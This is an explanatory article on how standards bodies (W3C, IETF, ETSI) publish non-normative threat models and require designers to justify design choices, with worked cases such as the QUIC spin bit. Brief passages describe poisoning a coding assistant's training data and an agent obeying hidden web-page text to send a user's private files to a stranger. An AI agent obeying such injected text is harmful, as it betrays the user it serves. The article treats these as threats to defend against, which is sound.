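# Non-normative threat models in AI safety standards and the justification of design choices

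## What a threat model is and what "non-normative" means in a standard

A threat model is a document that describes a system, what can go wrong with it, what its designers do about that, and what risk remains. Software engineers have written threat models for more than 25 years, at first as an internal tool for finding design flaws. Standards bodies now write them too, for whole families of products such as Internet protocols, Web features, vehicles and, more recently, AI systems. They often publish the threat descriptions as non-normative text, which means that a company can claim to meet the standard without following that text. Separately, they require the company to show how it considered the threats and why it designed the product as it did.

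### The basic terms

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on programs it collects from public websites. A threat is a possible event, act or behaviour that could cause harm, such as somebody altering the training data so that the assistant learns to write insecure code. An attack is the concrete way a threat comes about, which here could be somebody uploading doctored programs to a site the company collects from. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the attack possible, such as a collection process that accepts programs without checking them. An asset is anything of value to the people concerned, in this case the reliability of the assistant's code and the security of the customers who use it. Harm is the adverse effect itself, such as a theft through a security flaw that the assistant wrote into a customer's payment system.

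A measure is anything people do to prevent, detect, limit or repair the effects of a threat. The company might accept programs only from known authors, or scan the assistant's output for common flaws. Some doctored programs will get past both. The risk left after the chosen measures is called the remaining risk, and somebody knowingly accepts it or passes it to someone else.

Most of these definitions follow the *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web. W3C uses the term "response" for what designers do about a threat, which is broader than "measure". A response can be eliminating the threat, reducing it, transferring it to someone else, or accepting it, which may mean doing nothing.

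A threat can exist without an attacker. An assistant that deletes a customer's files because it misread an instruction is a threat, and W3C uses even the word "attack" for more than deliberate hostility. Security standards tend to be narrower. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines threat modelling as a process for finding and addressing security threats during design and development. This narrow definition fits misalignment badly. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended, so there may be no attacker, and people may discover it long after development has ended.

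### Shostack's four questions

The common skeleton of a threat model is a set of four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack, which Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, restate:

1. "What are we working on?" The answer describes the system, usually with a diagram. For the coding assistant it would show where the programs come from, who can change them on the way, and where the trained model runs.
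2. "What can go wrong?" Here the designers go through the diagram piece by piece and write down the threats, doctored programs among them.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Each threat gets a measure, or a reason for having none.
4. "Did we do a good job?" Somebody, preferably an outsider, looks for threats that the designers missed and for measures that do not work.

W3C has adapted these into five questions. It adds one about who may use the system or be affected by it, and changes the last to whether the analysis is good enough for the current stage of the work. W3C's editors also suggest treating every assumption as a possible source of threats. If the company assumes that the website's moderators remove doctored programs, it should ask what happens when they don't.

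Kohnfelder and Shostack call the resulting document the "primary engineering record" of a design's security analysis. They expect it to show limits as well as defences. For example, designers may state that they do not protect against someone with physical access to the machine, or against a dishonest administrator. The threat model is therefore a natural place to record the justification for a design, meaning the reasons it is adequate given the threats considered, including the reasons for leaving out a threat or a measure. W3C adds that a decision that something is out of scope belongs in the record but does not count as a response.

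### Normative and non-normative text

Normative text in a standard is the text that anyone who claims to conform must follow. Non-normative text, which many standards bodies call informative, explains or advises, and nobody has to follow it to conform. A single document usually contains both. Standard Norge's *Å skrive en standard* (2020), training material for people who write standards in Norway, lists the requirements, normative annexes and normative references as normative, and the foreword, introduction, notes, examples, informative annexes and bibliography as non-normative.

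"Must follow" usually applies only to a company that claims to meet the standard. Other companies can ignore it, but contracts and laws can make that expensive. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is one that the standards bodies make at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the law the standard covers. prEN 18282, the draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI, is a candidate harmonised standard.

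Drafters use verbs to signal how binding a sentence is. KAN (2015), a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, sets out the convention that the international bodies use. "Shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation. "Should" recommends one possibility among several. "May" gives permission, and "can" indicates that something is possible. ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct citation, so that only "shall" marks a requirement.

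The verb alone does not settle the matter, because the type of document comes first. W3C writes in its guide that a threat model "must" specify the framework and process used. Nobody has to obey, since the guide is a draft Note and W3C itself does not endorse it. The main types look like this:

| Body | Type of document | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| IETF (Internet protocols) | Standards Track | Specifications that implementers conform to, at two levels: Proposed Standard and Internet Standard |
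| IETF | Best Current Practice | The community's agreed view of how best to do something |
| IETF | Informational | Published for information; not an Internet Standard |
| W3C (the Web) | Recommendation | W3C's finished standard; can contain requirements |
| W3C | Note | A group's guidance, without endorsement by W3C or its members |
| ISO (international, most industries) | Standard with requirements | "Shall" clauses to which an organisation can claim conformity |
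| ISO | Guidance standard | Recommendations |
| ISO | Technical report | Information and explanation |
| ETSI (European telecommunications and IT) | EN (European Standard) | Can contain requirements; national bodies adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |
| ETSI | TS (Technical Specification) | Can contain requirements; no national adoption |
| ETSI | TR (Technical Report) | Explanation and examples |
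| NIST (US standards institute) | AI guidance | Voluntary advice |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes all its document types in one series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs), and outsiders often mistake every RFC for a standard. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft replacement for the 1996 rules, write that Informational documents are not Internet Standards "in any sense". Best Current Practice documents, such as RFC 7258 on mass surveillance, are harder to classify. Bradner (1996), in *Internet Standards Process*, warned against treating them as a stronger kind of Informational RFC, because they go through much the same review as a standard but suit different content.

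A proposed change would slightly alter even the lowest status, Informational. In 1996 Bradner wrote that an Informational RFC does not represent a consensus or recommendation of the Internet community. Salz and Bradner's draft omits that sentence, and its June 2026 IETF version forbids publication on the IETF stream without IETF consensus. If the change takes effect, an Informational threat model from an IETF working group could reflect agreement that a threat exists, but it would still not oblige anyone to act on it.

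ETSI's AI security work includes all three of its document types. The European Standard contains the requirements, a Technical Specification covers how to assess conformity with them, and a Technical Report gives implementation examples. ETSI also lists two NIST publications, a risk management framework and a taxonomy of attacks, among references that may help a reader but "are not required for conformance".

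### Three things a standard can make binding

Calling a threat model "non-normative" leaves open which part of it is optional. A committee can require every designer to accept that a threat exists. It can require every designer to examine threats and record the result, without requiring any particular measure. Or it can require a particular measure. The following clauses, invented for illustration, treat one threat in each of these ways.

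| What binds the designer | Possible wording | What an auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| The threat description | "The designer shall include the alteration of training data by an attacker in the list of threats to the system." | The threat is on the list |
| The duty to consider it | "The designer shall examine whether an attacker could alter the training data, and shall record the finding, the measures chosen and the reasons." | A record exists and its reasons hold up |
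| The measure | "The designer shall compute a hash of each training file on receipt, and shall reject any file whose hash has changed before training." | The hashes exist and the check runs |

(A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone changes the file.)

Suppose a designer trains a model only on data from her own simulator, on a machine with no network connection. If the standard makes the threat description binding, she has to list a threat that hardly applies to her. If it makes the measure binding, she has to compute hashes that protect her from almost nothing. If it requires her only to consider the threat, she has to write a paragraph explaining why outsiders cannot reach the data.

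The other designer collects programs from public websites. His hashes all match, so he conforms to the binding measure. But if the attacker doctored the programs before he collected them, the hashes record the doctored version and his model is still compromised. A duty to consider would at least have required him to ask where in the chain an attacker could get in, though it could not guarantee a good answer.

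Real standards mix the three. ETSI uses "shall" to require developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks, and "should" to recommend that their threat modelling address attacks such as data poisoning, its term for the introduction of malicious data into training sets. It also requires designers to apply checks and sanitisation to data, though the requirement is loose enough to leave most of the choice open. Developers who use public data must also document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explains in the same provision that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The documentation won't stop the attack, but it lets a developer find out later whether a reported poisoning reached its own data.

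### Why keep the threat description non-normative

Attacks change faster than standards do. ETSI first published its AI requirements as a Technical Specification in April 2025, put them through a three-month approval procedure that autumn, and published them as a European Standard in December. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, about 17 months after the text first appeared. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and under ETSI's rules a dated reference means that edition only. Because the reference is guidance, designers don't have to conform to it, whereas a binding reference would have tied them in 2026 to a list from 2023.

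Products also differ in more ways than a committee can foresee for everything in its scope. Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that the same component meets very different inputs on a private network and on the public Internet. Consequences vary too, since a leaked transaction number may be harmless while a leaked social security number could allow identity fraud. Harm also depends on whose perspective one takes. Their example is a medical implant that only healthcare staff configure, but that broadcasts personal information around the clock. The staff may see nothing wrong even though the patient has lost their privacy.

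A third argument for keeping a threat model non-normative is that a designer given a fixed list will stop at its end. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. W3C advises against aiming for completeness because a very long list is hard to write, review and maintain, and a manageable set of well-chosen threats serves readers better. That advice is about usability and isn't evidence of how designers behave. A hurried designer could just as easily treat an informative annex as a checklist. But non-normative status does prevent designers from claiming to have met the standard simply by reaching the end of the list.

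### What it costs

KAN says users of a standard "can happily ignore" informative annexes and still comply, so ignoring this guidance won't make a company fail an audit. But KAN warns that in a dispute, a judge or a contractual partner might decide that the company knew the content and should have followed it. The company can then lose a lawsuit over the same guidance despite passing its audit. KAN recommends that committees decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it isn't, consider leaving the text out. That is sound advice for a hazard the committee can reach a decision on. It works less well for a threat that looks serious but that nobody yet knows how to turn into a requirement, because leaving it out would also deprive designers of the warning.

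A binding duty to consider the threats partly makes up for the threat model being only guidance, because an auditor can ask for a record. But checking that the record exists is much easier than checking that its reasoning is sound, and a designer who writes "considered, risk low" beside each threat may have satisfied the clause as written.

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that companies should publish their threat models so that customers can see when an obvious threat is missing. They make this case in a position paper and leave testing the claims to future work. The usual objection is that publishing a threat model helps attackers. W3C replies that the chance of attackers reading the document and changing their behaviour is modest at best, but it offers no measurements either.

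### Why learned systems are harder

All of this is harder for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules their designers wrote. In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually trace a fault to particular lines and compare them with the specification. A neural network has no such lines, and its developers specify its behaviour only in outline. They also cannot estimate its reliability from its parts, as engineers can for a braking system by combining the measured failure rates of its valves and other components. Nobody has failure rates for the components of a language model, and it is unclear what the components would be.

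New failures also appear after release. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, and that developers treat a major update as a new model and retest its security. It also asks both to recognise that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

People agree on what the threat of data poisoning is, but researchers dispute how likely the various forms of misalignment are and what would count as evidence of them. A committee that wrote a binding description of misalignment would have to take sides in that dispute, and might have to reverse itself within a year or two. In an informative annex, it can describe the possibility, set out the evidence so far and revise the text later. However, such guidance is weakest where the threat is most disputed, because a developer who doubts that the threat is real can skip the annex unless a separate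 clause requires a response.

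## How Internet standards ask designers to justify decisions about mass surveillance

Every specification the IETF publishes as an RFC must have a Security Considerations section. Since 2014 the IETF has also expected designers to be able to explain how they considered mass surveillance, which it calls pervasive monitoring. One document contains this duty to explain, and another, with a lower status, describes the attacker.

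### What every specification must say about attacks

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the rules for the security section of an RFC, because earlier security sections had been fairly weak. It is a Best Current Practice, and it binds the people who write specifications, not the companies that later build products from them.

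Rescorla and Korver use "threat model" narrowly, to mean a description of what an attacker can do. Their usual attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end. If Alice sends her bank a payment order, the attacker can read, delete or alter any packet on the way, and can forge packets that appear to come from the bank. They assume he has not broken into Alice's laptop or the bank's server, because defending against an attacker who has is "extraordinarily difficult".

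Authors must then describe:

- which attacks are out of scope, and why
- which attacks are in scope
- which of the attacks in scope the protocol is susceptible to
- which of them it protects against

Designers must consider at least eavesdropping, replay (resending a recorded message), message insertion, deletion and modification, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two parties and impersonates each to the other. They must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which keep legitimate users from using a system.

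No protocol has to resist all of these. Rescorla and Korver give the example of SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. According to the security text they reproduce for it, even fairly casual users can make a message look as if someone else sent it. Authors can therefore follow the rules with a weak protocol as long as they describe its weakness. However, Rescorla and Korver note that the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves RFCs from the IETF, will generally reject a standards-track protocol without strong authentication, so following the rules does not guarantee approval.

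Designers have to justify leaving out an attack. For example, a designer who expects her protocol to run only inside company networks, behind a firewall, still has to discuss its use across the open Internet, if only to explain why that use is out of scope. Rescorla and Korver give three reasons: people often end up using such protocols on the Internet anyway, a network that looks closed may have openings, and a firewall does not protect against insiders. Designers should also describe the remaining risk, such as the risk from a cipher whose key is too short.

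RFC 3552 therefore combines a short binding list of threats with a broad duty to consider others. It has changed little since 2003, although the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists two later RFCs that update it. One, RFC 9416, covers the temporary numbers that protocols use as identifiers, and the IETF now groups it with RFC 3552 as BCP 72. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a full replacement under the original title. McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, called RFC 3552 a candidate for an update because threats had changed so much. Both drafts expired, so in 2026 designers still work from the 2003 list.

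### The duty to justify decisions about surveillance

In June 2013 the press began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the bulk interception of Internet traffic. The IETF discussed them at its meeting that November. Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) recorded the outcome six months later in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), also a Best Current Practice.

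RFC 7258, "Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack", defines pervasive monitoring as widespread surveillance through the intrusive gathering of content or of metadata, such as who contacted whom. Its techniques are old, but it differs from other attacks because it is indiscriminate and very large in scale. The RFC uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement. The attacker's motive doesn't matter, because an intelligence agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same wiretap, and a protocol can't stop one of them while letting the others through.

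This definition let the IETF agree on a design goal without first agreeing whether any government's programme was justified. Farrell and Tschofenig put legal and political questions outside the IETF's scope.

Farrell and Tschofenig say that designers must consider pervasive monitoring and, if it is relevant to their work, "be able to justify related design decisions". They prescribe no measures, because attacks and defences will both change. They do not require a new section in each specification, but designers must have a good answer if somebody asks whether pervasive monitoring is relevant and how they considered it. They also advise designers to seek review early, since changing a protocol's architecture late takes a lot of work.

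Farrell and Tschofenig also write that making networks unmanageable in order to prevent surveillance is "not an acceptable outcome". Some monitoring is useful, since network operators inspect traffic to find faults and spam filters have to read mail. They expect a balance between preventing surveillance and managing networks to emerge from real cases.

RFC 7258 is mildly worded, with none of the capitalised MUSTs found in RFC 3552. Its authority comes from the community's agreement. The IESG and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises on the Internet's overall design, jointly produced earlier statements of this kind. Farrell and Tschofenig's text instead went through the IETF's own process so that it would reflect the consensus of the whole community.

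### The description of the attacker

*Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) describes the threat in detail. It appeared as RFC 7624, 15 months after RFC 7258 established the duty to justify design decisions about mass surveillance. RFC 7624 is an Informational document that carries the consensus of the IAB, not of the IETF. Designers may use it to answer the question in RFC 7258, but they don't have to. Someone who disagrees with part of it can still meet the duty by giving a good answer of their own.

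Barnes and colleagues begin with an idealised eavesdropper. It can see every packet anywhere between sender and recipient, read data stored on systems along the way, and share what it learns with similar attackers, but it never blocks, changes or injects anything. Barnes and colleagues treat these abilities as a lower bound on what real attackers can do, and remark that before 2013 most people outside network security would have thought this model close to paranoid. By 2015 they could cite reports that the British agency GCHQ had access to around 1,500 major cables, and that the NSA had tapped the links between large companies' data centres.

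Encryption stops this attacker from reading messages, but the attacker can still infer a lot from the traffic. Suppose Bob opens an encrypted web page about a disease. The eavesdropper can see the addresses of his computer and the server, and how much data passed between them. If the eavesdropper has already measured the pages on that site, the amount of data may reveal which one Bob read. His computer may also have looked up the site's name first in an unencrypted request.

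From the reported programmes, Barnes and colleagues derive six classes of attack:

| Class of attack | What the attacker does | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Reads data in transit | Access to the data |
| Passive inference | Draws conclusions from encrypted or partial data | Access and processing |
| Active attack | Changes or injects data in transit | Access that allows sending, and processing |
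| Static key exfiltration | Obtains an encryption key once or rarely | A one-time interaction |
| Dynamic key exfiltration | Obtains the keys for each session | Continuing interaction, or a change to code |
| Content exfiltration | Obtains stored data | Continuing interaction in bulk |

The three exfiltration attacks need a collaborator, a legitimate participant who passes keys or data to the attacker. The collaborator may do this knowingly, as when a website operator hands over its private key, or unknowingly, as when somebody has tampered with its random number generator so that the attacker can predict its keys. Barnes and colleagues note that Security Considerations sections have traditionally left out such attacks because they happen outside the protocol.

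A protocol's design affects how difficult and risky it is to monitor. If the protocol sends messages unencrypted, an attacker can read them by secretly tapping a cable. If it encrypts them, an attacker who wants the content has to interfere with the traffic or get help from someone who holds the keys, and both make discovery more likely. Farrell and Tschofenig use "mitigation" to mean making an attack more difficult or risky, which may not stop it.

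Barnes and colleagues based their threat model on published and verified attacks, so a sceptical designer could dispute the right response but could hardly deny that the attacker existed. People who describe misalignment mostly lack this advantage.

### One decision from start to finish: the spin bit

QUIC is a protocol for moving data between programs such as browsers and web servers. Iyengar and Thomson specify it in *QUIC* (RFC 9000), a Proposed Standard. It encrypts as much of each packet as is practical, which protects users but also hides information that operators had relied on. In TCP, the older protocol for the same job, anyone along the path can read the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, which operators used to measure delay. According to *draft-trammell-quic-spin-03*, a version of a proposal to restore that ability, these methods cannot easily carry over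 to QUIC.

The proposal was to leave one bit in each packet, called the latency spin bit, unencrypted. The server sends back the last value it received from the client, and the client sends the opposite of the last value it received from the server. Suppose a packet takes 20 milliseconds in each direction. The client starts by sending 0s. The first 0 comes back 40 milliseconds later, so the client switches to 1s. The first 1 comes back after another 40 milliseconds, and the client switches to 0s again. An operator who sees the bit change every 40 milliseconds knows that the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, without decrypting anything.

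An observer who sees both directions learns slightly more. Trammell explains in an earlier experimental draft that such an observer can split the delay into the client's side and the server's side. This helps show whose network is slow, but it also narrows down where the client could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the client's side of the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the client can be at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away.

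*HTTP/3 explained*, an online guide to the protocol that runs on QUIC, summarises the dispute over the spin bit in *quic spinbit*. Supporters argued that operators need to measure latency, and opponents disliked the potential information leak. The proposal, *The Addition of a Spin Bit to the QUIC Transport Protocol*, claims "negligible privacy risk".

For most users that claim is plausible. Databases already map network addresses to locations, as Barnes and colleagues point out, so a distance of up to 1,000 kilometres adds little. Observers can also measure the initial round-trip time from the opening exchange of a QUIC connection, with or without the spin bit. The bit mainly lets them keep measuring round-trip time for as long as the connection lasts.

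The risk is greater for people who hide their location. A journalist in Nairobi might route her traffic through a relay in Frankfurt. An observer near Frankfurt would see the relay's address, but the delay on the client's side would include the trip to Nairobi and be far too long for a computer in Frankfurt. This suggests that someone farther away is using the relay, though it doesn't identify her.

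The designers settled on making the bit optional and requiring a way to turn it off. Trammell's draft had only recommended that software let administrators disable the bit, and that it switch the bit off at random on some connections. New text on the working group's IETF mailing list made support for the bit optional and turned both recommendations into requirements. Martin Thomson (2019), one of the editors of QUIC, approved a version of that text in April 2019, with changes.

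The final rule in RFC 9000 lets each endpoint decide whether to use the bit. Even where the administrator has left it on, the endpoint must switch it off for a random selection of its traffic, either on at least one network path in 16 or for one connection ID (the label that QUIC uses to recognise a connection) in 16. When the bit is off, the endpoint may send any value, and Iyengar and Thomson recommend a random one.

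The random switching protects people who turn the bit off deliberately. If only the journalist and a few others did so, its absence would mark them out. Client and server choose independently, and the signal works only if both leave the bit on. If each disables it on exactly one path in 16, the share of paths without a signal is:

1 − (15/16)² ≈ 12.1%

This is the "approximately one in eight" that Iyengar and Thomson give. An observer who finds no signal therefore learns little about why.

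The spin bit's design is a reasonable answer to the question in RFC 7258. The designers identified what the bit reveals, kept it because it has a legitimate use, and reduced the harm to people who don't want it. But anyone who wants to check their reasons has to piece them together from several sources. The section of RFC 9000 on the spin bit gives the rule and a short reason for the random switching, and refers the reader to a companion document on measurement. Much of the argument is in old drafts and mailing list messages. RFC 7258 permits this, because it requires designers to have an answer but doesn't require them to publish it.

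### The network operators' objection

*Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018), published as Informational RFC 8404, collects network operators' complaints that the IETF's response to surveillance was making their work harder. Operators look inside packets to trace faults that customers report. Some security products block known phishing sites by reading the site's name, which a browser may send unencrypted when it opens a connection. As encryption hides more of each packet, operators have to infer more from traffic patterns, which is less accurate.

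Moriarty and Morton appeal to RFC 7258's own warning against unmanageable networks. They report that numerous operators fully support strong encryption and accept that some current practices should end, and they don't ask the IETF to stop encrypting. Their stronger argument is that earlier discussion between designers and operators could prevent operators from undermining encryption. Some providers, for example, reacted to encrypted email by blocking the step in which two mail servers agree to encrypt, so the servers fell back to plain text.

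Opponents replied that some of the lost practices were not worth keeping. In May 2017 a participant on an IETF mailing list asked what operators needed beyond basic addressing information and congestion markings. He accepted that encryption would seriously affect operators who inspect the contents of packets or insert headers into web traffic, but wrote that many people considered this "a feature of encryption not a bug". One commenter in the IETF's ballot on the document objected that an RFC listing the problems of encryption was inconsistent with the IETF's move towards encrypting everything. But Benoît Claise, who voted for publication in the same ballot, read the document as saying that encryption makes operators' lives harder, so they should look for other ways to manage networks.

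Both sides have a point, because "network management" covers very different practices. Measuring delay and adding a tracking identifier to a customer's web requests may both depend on unencrypted traffic, but only measuring delay helps keep the network running. The spin bit shows that designers can sometimes support the useful kind of practice without exposing content. Moriarty and Morton describe a sample of practices and do not measure how much worse networks run under encryption. Their document is a good reason to consult operators, but it isn't evidence that encryption has made networks unmanageable.

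### Who asks, and what happens if the answer is poor

RFC 7258 doesn't specify who should ask designers to justify their decisions about mass surveillance, and it sets no penalty for a bad answer. Anyone on a working group's mailing list can ask. Members of the IESG are the last people who can ask before publication. A member can enter a "Discuss", which holds up the document until somebody resolves the objection, or an "Abstain", which withholds support without blocking the document.

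The ballot on RFC 8404 shows how this works, though the document describes practices, not a protocol. Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote RFC 3552, entered a Discuss. At the end of February 2018 he changed it to an Abstain, giving up his power to block the document, so his colleagues wouldn't have to read it by the next day. But Warren Kumari, the member responsible for the document, wrote on the IETF mailing list that he still wanted to make sure the right thing happened, and asked Rescorla to look at a new version. Alissa Cooper had also abstained, while thanking the authors for their work on earlier comments.

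The IETF published the document that July without the usual claim of consensus. On the IETF's tracking pages, the field for the consensus statement is "Yes" for a January draft by Moriarty and Morton and "No" for their draft that became the RFC. The published RFC states that the IESG approved it but omits the sentence about the consensus of the IETF community that appears in RFC 7258.

So designers who give a poor answer may face delays, have to rewrite their work and perhaps lose support, if a reviewer notices the problem and persists. This is a real check, but it depends on a few busy experts and ends at publication. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledge that the IETF doesn't control how companies implement or deploy its protocols. A company could ship QUIC software that never disables the spin bit, which would violate a MUST in RFC 9000, but RFC 7258 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

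### What this means for AI agents

Anyone can also submit a threat model for AI agents to the IETF as an Internet-Draft, which is a working document. An individual's draft carries no IETF consensus, and the notice on Nir and Westerlund's draft states that it has "no formal standing" in the standards process. The same is true of individual drafts on the security of AI agents or of the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. Such a draft may be a useful list of threats, but designers don't have to consider it, and it expires after about six months unless somebody revises it.

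If a protocol for agents became an RFC, RFC 3552 would apply to it, but the attacker that RFC 3552 usually assumes would be a poor fit. Suppose an agent is reading a web page for its user, and hidden text on the page tells it to send the user's private files to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker succeeds without touching the network, even though every connection is encrypted and every server is authentic. The failure is in the agent, which is one of the endpoints that Rescorla and Korver usually assume to be sound.

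Barnes and colleagues' categories fit better, with the agent as an unwitting collaborator and the attack as content exfiltration. But their document is guidance, and they say authors have traditionally left out this kind of attack. Under RFC 3552, the designers could declare it out of scope as long as they gave a reason. They could say that it happens outside the protocol, and reviewers would have to decide whether that is good enough for a protocol whose main purpose is to let agents read other people's text and act on it.

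## How Web standards publish threat models beside the specification

W3C asks the groups that write its specifications to publish a threat model with each specification. Its Security Interest Group has endorsed the *Threat Modeling Guide*, but W3C's members have not, so no group has to follow it. Simone Onofri (2026), who leads security work at W3C, wrote in February that the guide was still a draft that W3C was testing with groups.

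W3C's process requires groups to seek wide review of their specifications, including a security review, and W3C describes checking for a threat model as a key part of that security review. A group that ignores the guide breaks no rule, but it should expect reviewers to ask for the reasoning it left out.

A short threat model can go in the specification's Security Considerations section. W3C suggests that groups publish a long one as a separate Note, and that the specification list the threats by name and link to the Note. W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials*, which covers digital credentials such as government-issued ones, is a separate document of this kind.

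### From four kinds of threat to five questions

The January 2026 version of the guide sorted threats by where they arise. W3C illustrated the four kinds with a visit to a website over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections:

| Kind of threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The group designed the specification to address it | A fake site poses as the one the user asked for |
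| Implementation | Implementers should consider it, but the specification doesn't cover it | Somebody steals the web server's private key |
| External | Its solution lies outside the specification's scope | A quantum computer breaks the encryption |
| Dependency | It comes from another technology that the specification relies on | A weakness in TCP/IP, the protocols that carry the traffic |

The draft's entry on dependencies consisted of scrambled fragments of the entry on quantum computers. By June the editors had replaced the fragments with a list of the technologies the Web depends on and advice to study their threat models.

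Sorting threats this way shows readers who should deal with each one, but not what anyone did about it. The version of 23 June 2026 is instead built around W3C's five questions, the fourth of which is how the group addresses each threat and where it documents the response. W3C keeps the four kinds as optional labels, adds a fifth kind for threats that arise in deployment, and warns that labels don't replace the analysis.

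The June version also broadens what can count as the source of a threat. In January, W3C started from a "threat actor" with goals and motives, and suggested imagining motives even for dangers with no actor behind them. In June, it allowed the source to be an accident, a failed component or a bad incentive. If an assistant deletes files because it misread an instruction, the June version can describe the threat without the imaginary adversary that the January version would have needed.

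W3C removed some fixed lists as well. The January version had an appendix of attacks that anyone defining a file format "MUST" consider, including hidden executable code and compressed files that expand until they overwhelm the computer. It had a similar appendix for Web APIs, the functions that browsers offer to websites. The June version has neither appendix, and authors now choose their own way of finding threats.

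### Threats that a requirement would handle badly

In January W3C asked groups to include threats for which "normative constraints are deemed too restrictive". A group understands these threats and could write rules against them, but the rules would do more harm than good.

For example, W3C suggests protecting a server's private key from theft by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that uses the key on the server's behalf without releasing it. Requiring every web server to have one would burden somebody who runs a recipe blog on cheap hosting, where a stolen key does far less damage than at a bank. The group can instead leave the module optional and describe the threat, so that the bank's engineers know about it.

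W3C considers this category especially important for specifications that leave many choices to implementers, because the group may already know that some of the permitted choices are risky. The group keeps the text non-normative here because a mandatory rule would be too burdensome, even though it knows which rule would work.

### Where each threat ends up

The main addition in June was a mapping. W3C asks groups to connect each threat to at least one documented outcome:

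- a normative requirement in the specification
- an explanation in the Security Considerations or Privacy Considerations section
- a requirement or note for implementers
- an assumption, such as that the user's operating system is sound
- a transfer of responsibility to somebody else, such as a bank or browser maker
- the group's reasons for accepting the threat
- a remaining threat, which is still possible after everything else

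W3C wants the threat model to link to the exact place where the response to a threat appears. For example, if an attacker on the network could change a request before it reaches the browser, the group might respond by offering the feature only on secure pages. The threat model should then link to that requirement, because a reviewer can't check a threat marked only as "mitigated".

Groups record out-of-scope decisions separately, because ruling a threat out of scope limits the analysis but doesn't reduce the threat. If the threat still matters to implementers or users, W3C asks the group to state the boundary of its analysis and, if known, who is expected to handle threats outside it. This goes further than the IETF's RFC 3552, which asks designers only to explain why a threat is out of scope.

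W3C's own editors find the categories hard to apply. In January they labelled TLS encryption a mitigation of network surveillance, and in June they relabelled it a transfer. Under their rule, a transfer entry should name who takes over the threat, but the June entry doesn't. "Reduce" would have been a better label, since encryption makes the traffic much harder to read.

### A payment of 10 dollars that becomes 100

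W3C gives the example of a feature that lets a user confirm a payment in the browser and provides the bank with cryptographic evidence of the confirmation. A merchant might show the user a price of $10 and later claim the user approved $100.

Suppose the browser displays the payment in its own window and signs the details with a key on the user's device. The merchant passes the signed record to the bank. If the merchant changes 10 to 100 in the record, the signature no longer matches. If the merchant leaves the record alone but asks for 100 dollars, the bank sees that the amounts differ. A full entry for this invented design could look like this:

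| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Threat | A merchant shows the user 10 dollars and claims that the user approved 100. |
| Harm | The user loses 90 dollars. The bank has to investigate, and people trust the feature less. |
| Response: normative requirement | The browser shall display the amount, currency and payee in its own window, and shall sign exactly those values together with a number that it never reuses. |
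| Response: transfer to the bank | The bank pays only if the signature is valid, the amounts match and nobody has used the number before. |
| Assumptions | The attacker doesn't control the browser. A web page can't cover or imitate the browser's payment window. Banks carry out the checks. |
| Remaining threat | The merchant's page advertises 10 dollars but sends the browser a request for 100, and the user confirms it without reading the window. |
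| Reasons for acceptance | The browser can display the amount clearly but can't make the user read it. The user can still dispute the payment. |
| Scoping decision | The merchant takes the 10 dollars and never sends the goods. This concerns the sale, not the evidence of what the user approved. |

The number that the browser never reuses is there to prevent a second way of getting 100 dollars, in which the merchant submits the same valid record for 10 dollars ten times. A group might find this attack by questioning the assumption that each record reaches the bank only once.

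Transferring the threat to the bank is the weakest part of the design, because the specification can set what browsers sign but can't make a bank compare two numbers. W3C therefore asks the group to explain why such a transfer is reasonable. Here the group could answer that a bank may have to refund the customer if it skips the check. The remaining threat also leaves some responsibility with the user, so W3C would have the group consider accessibility. A blind user, for example, needs the browser to read out the amount before asking for confirmation.

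### When the analysis is good enough

W3C describes what a sufficient diagram, set of threats and set of responses look like, and doesn't use a score or a minimum number of threats.

The diagram is good enough if the group can use it to explain how the system works and where things could go wrong. If the group has to explain important behaviour that the diagram doesn't show, the diagram is incomplete. If it is too detailed to follow, the group should split it up.

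The threat model should cover the threats that affected the design, for example by leading to a requirement or an assumption, and document an outcome for each. Reviewers from outside the group then say whether a threat is missing or a response is too weak. An early draft needs less than a finished standard.

W3C advises against very long lists of threats and large spreadsheets. It recommends putting the most important threats first, for readers who won't finish the document. Its own example has ten threats.

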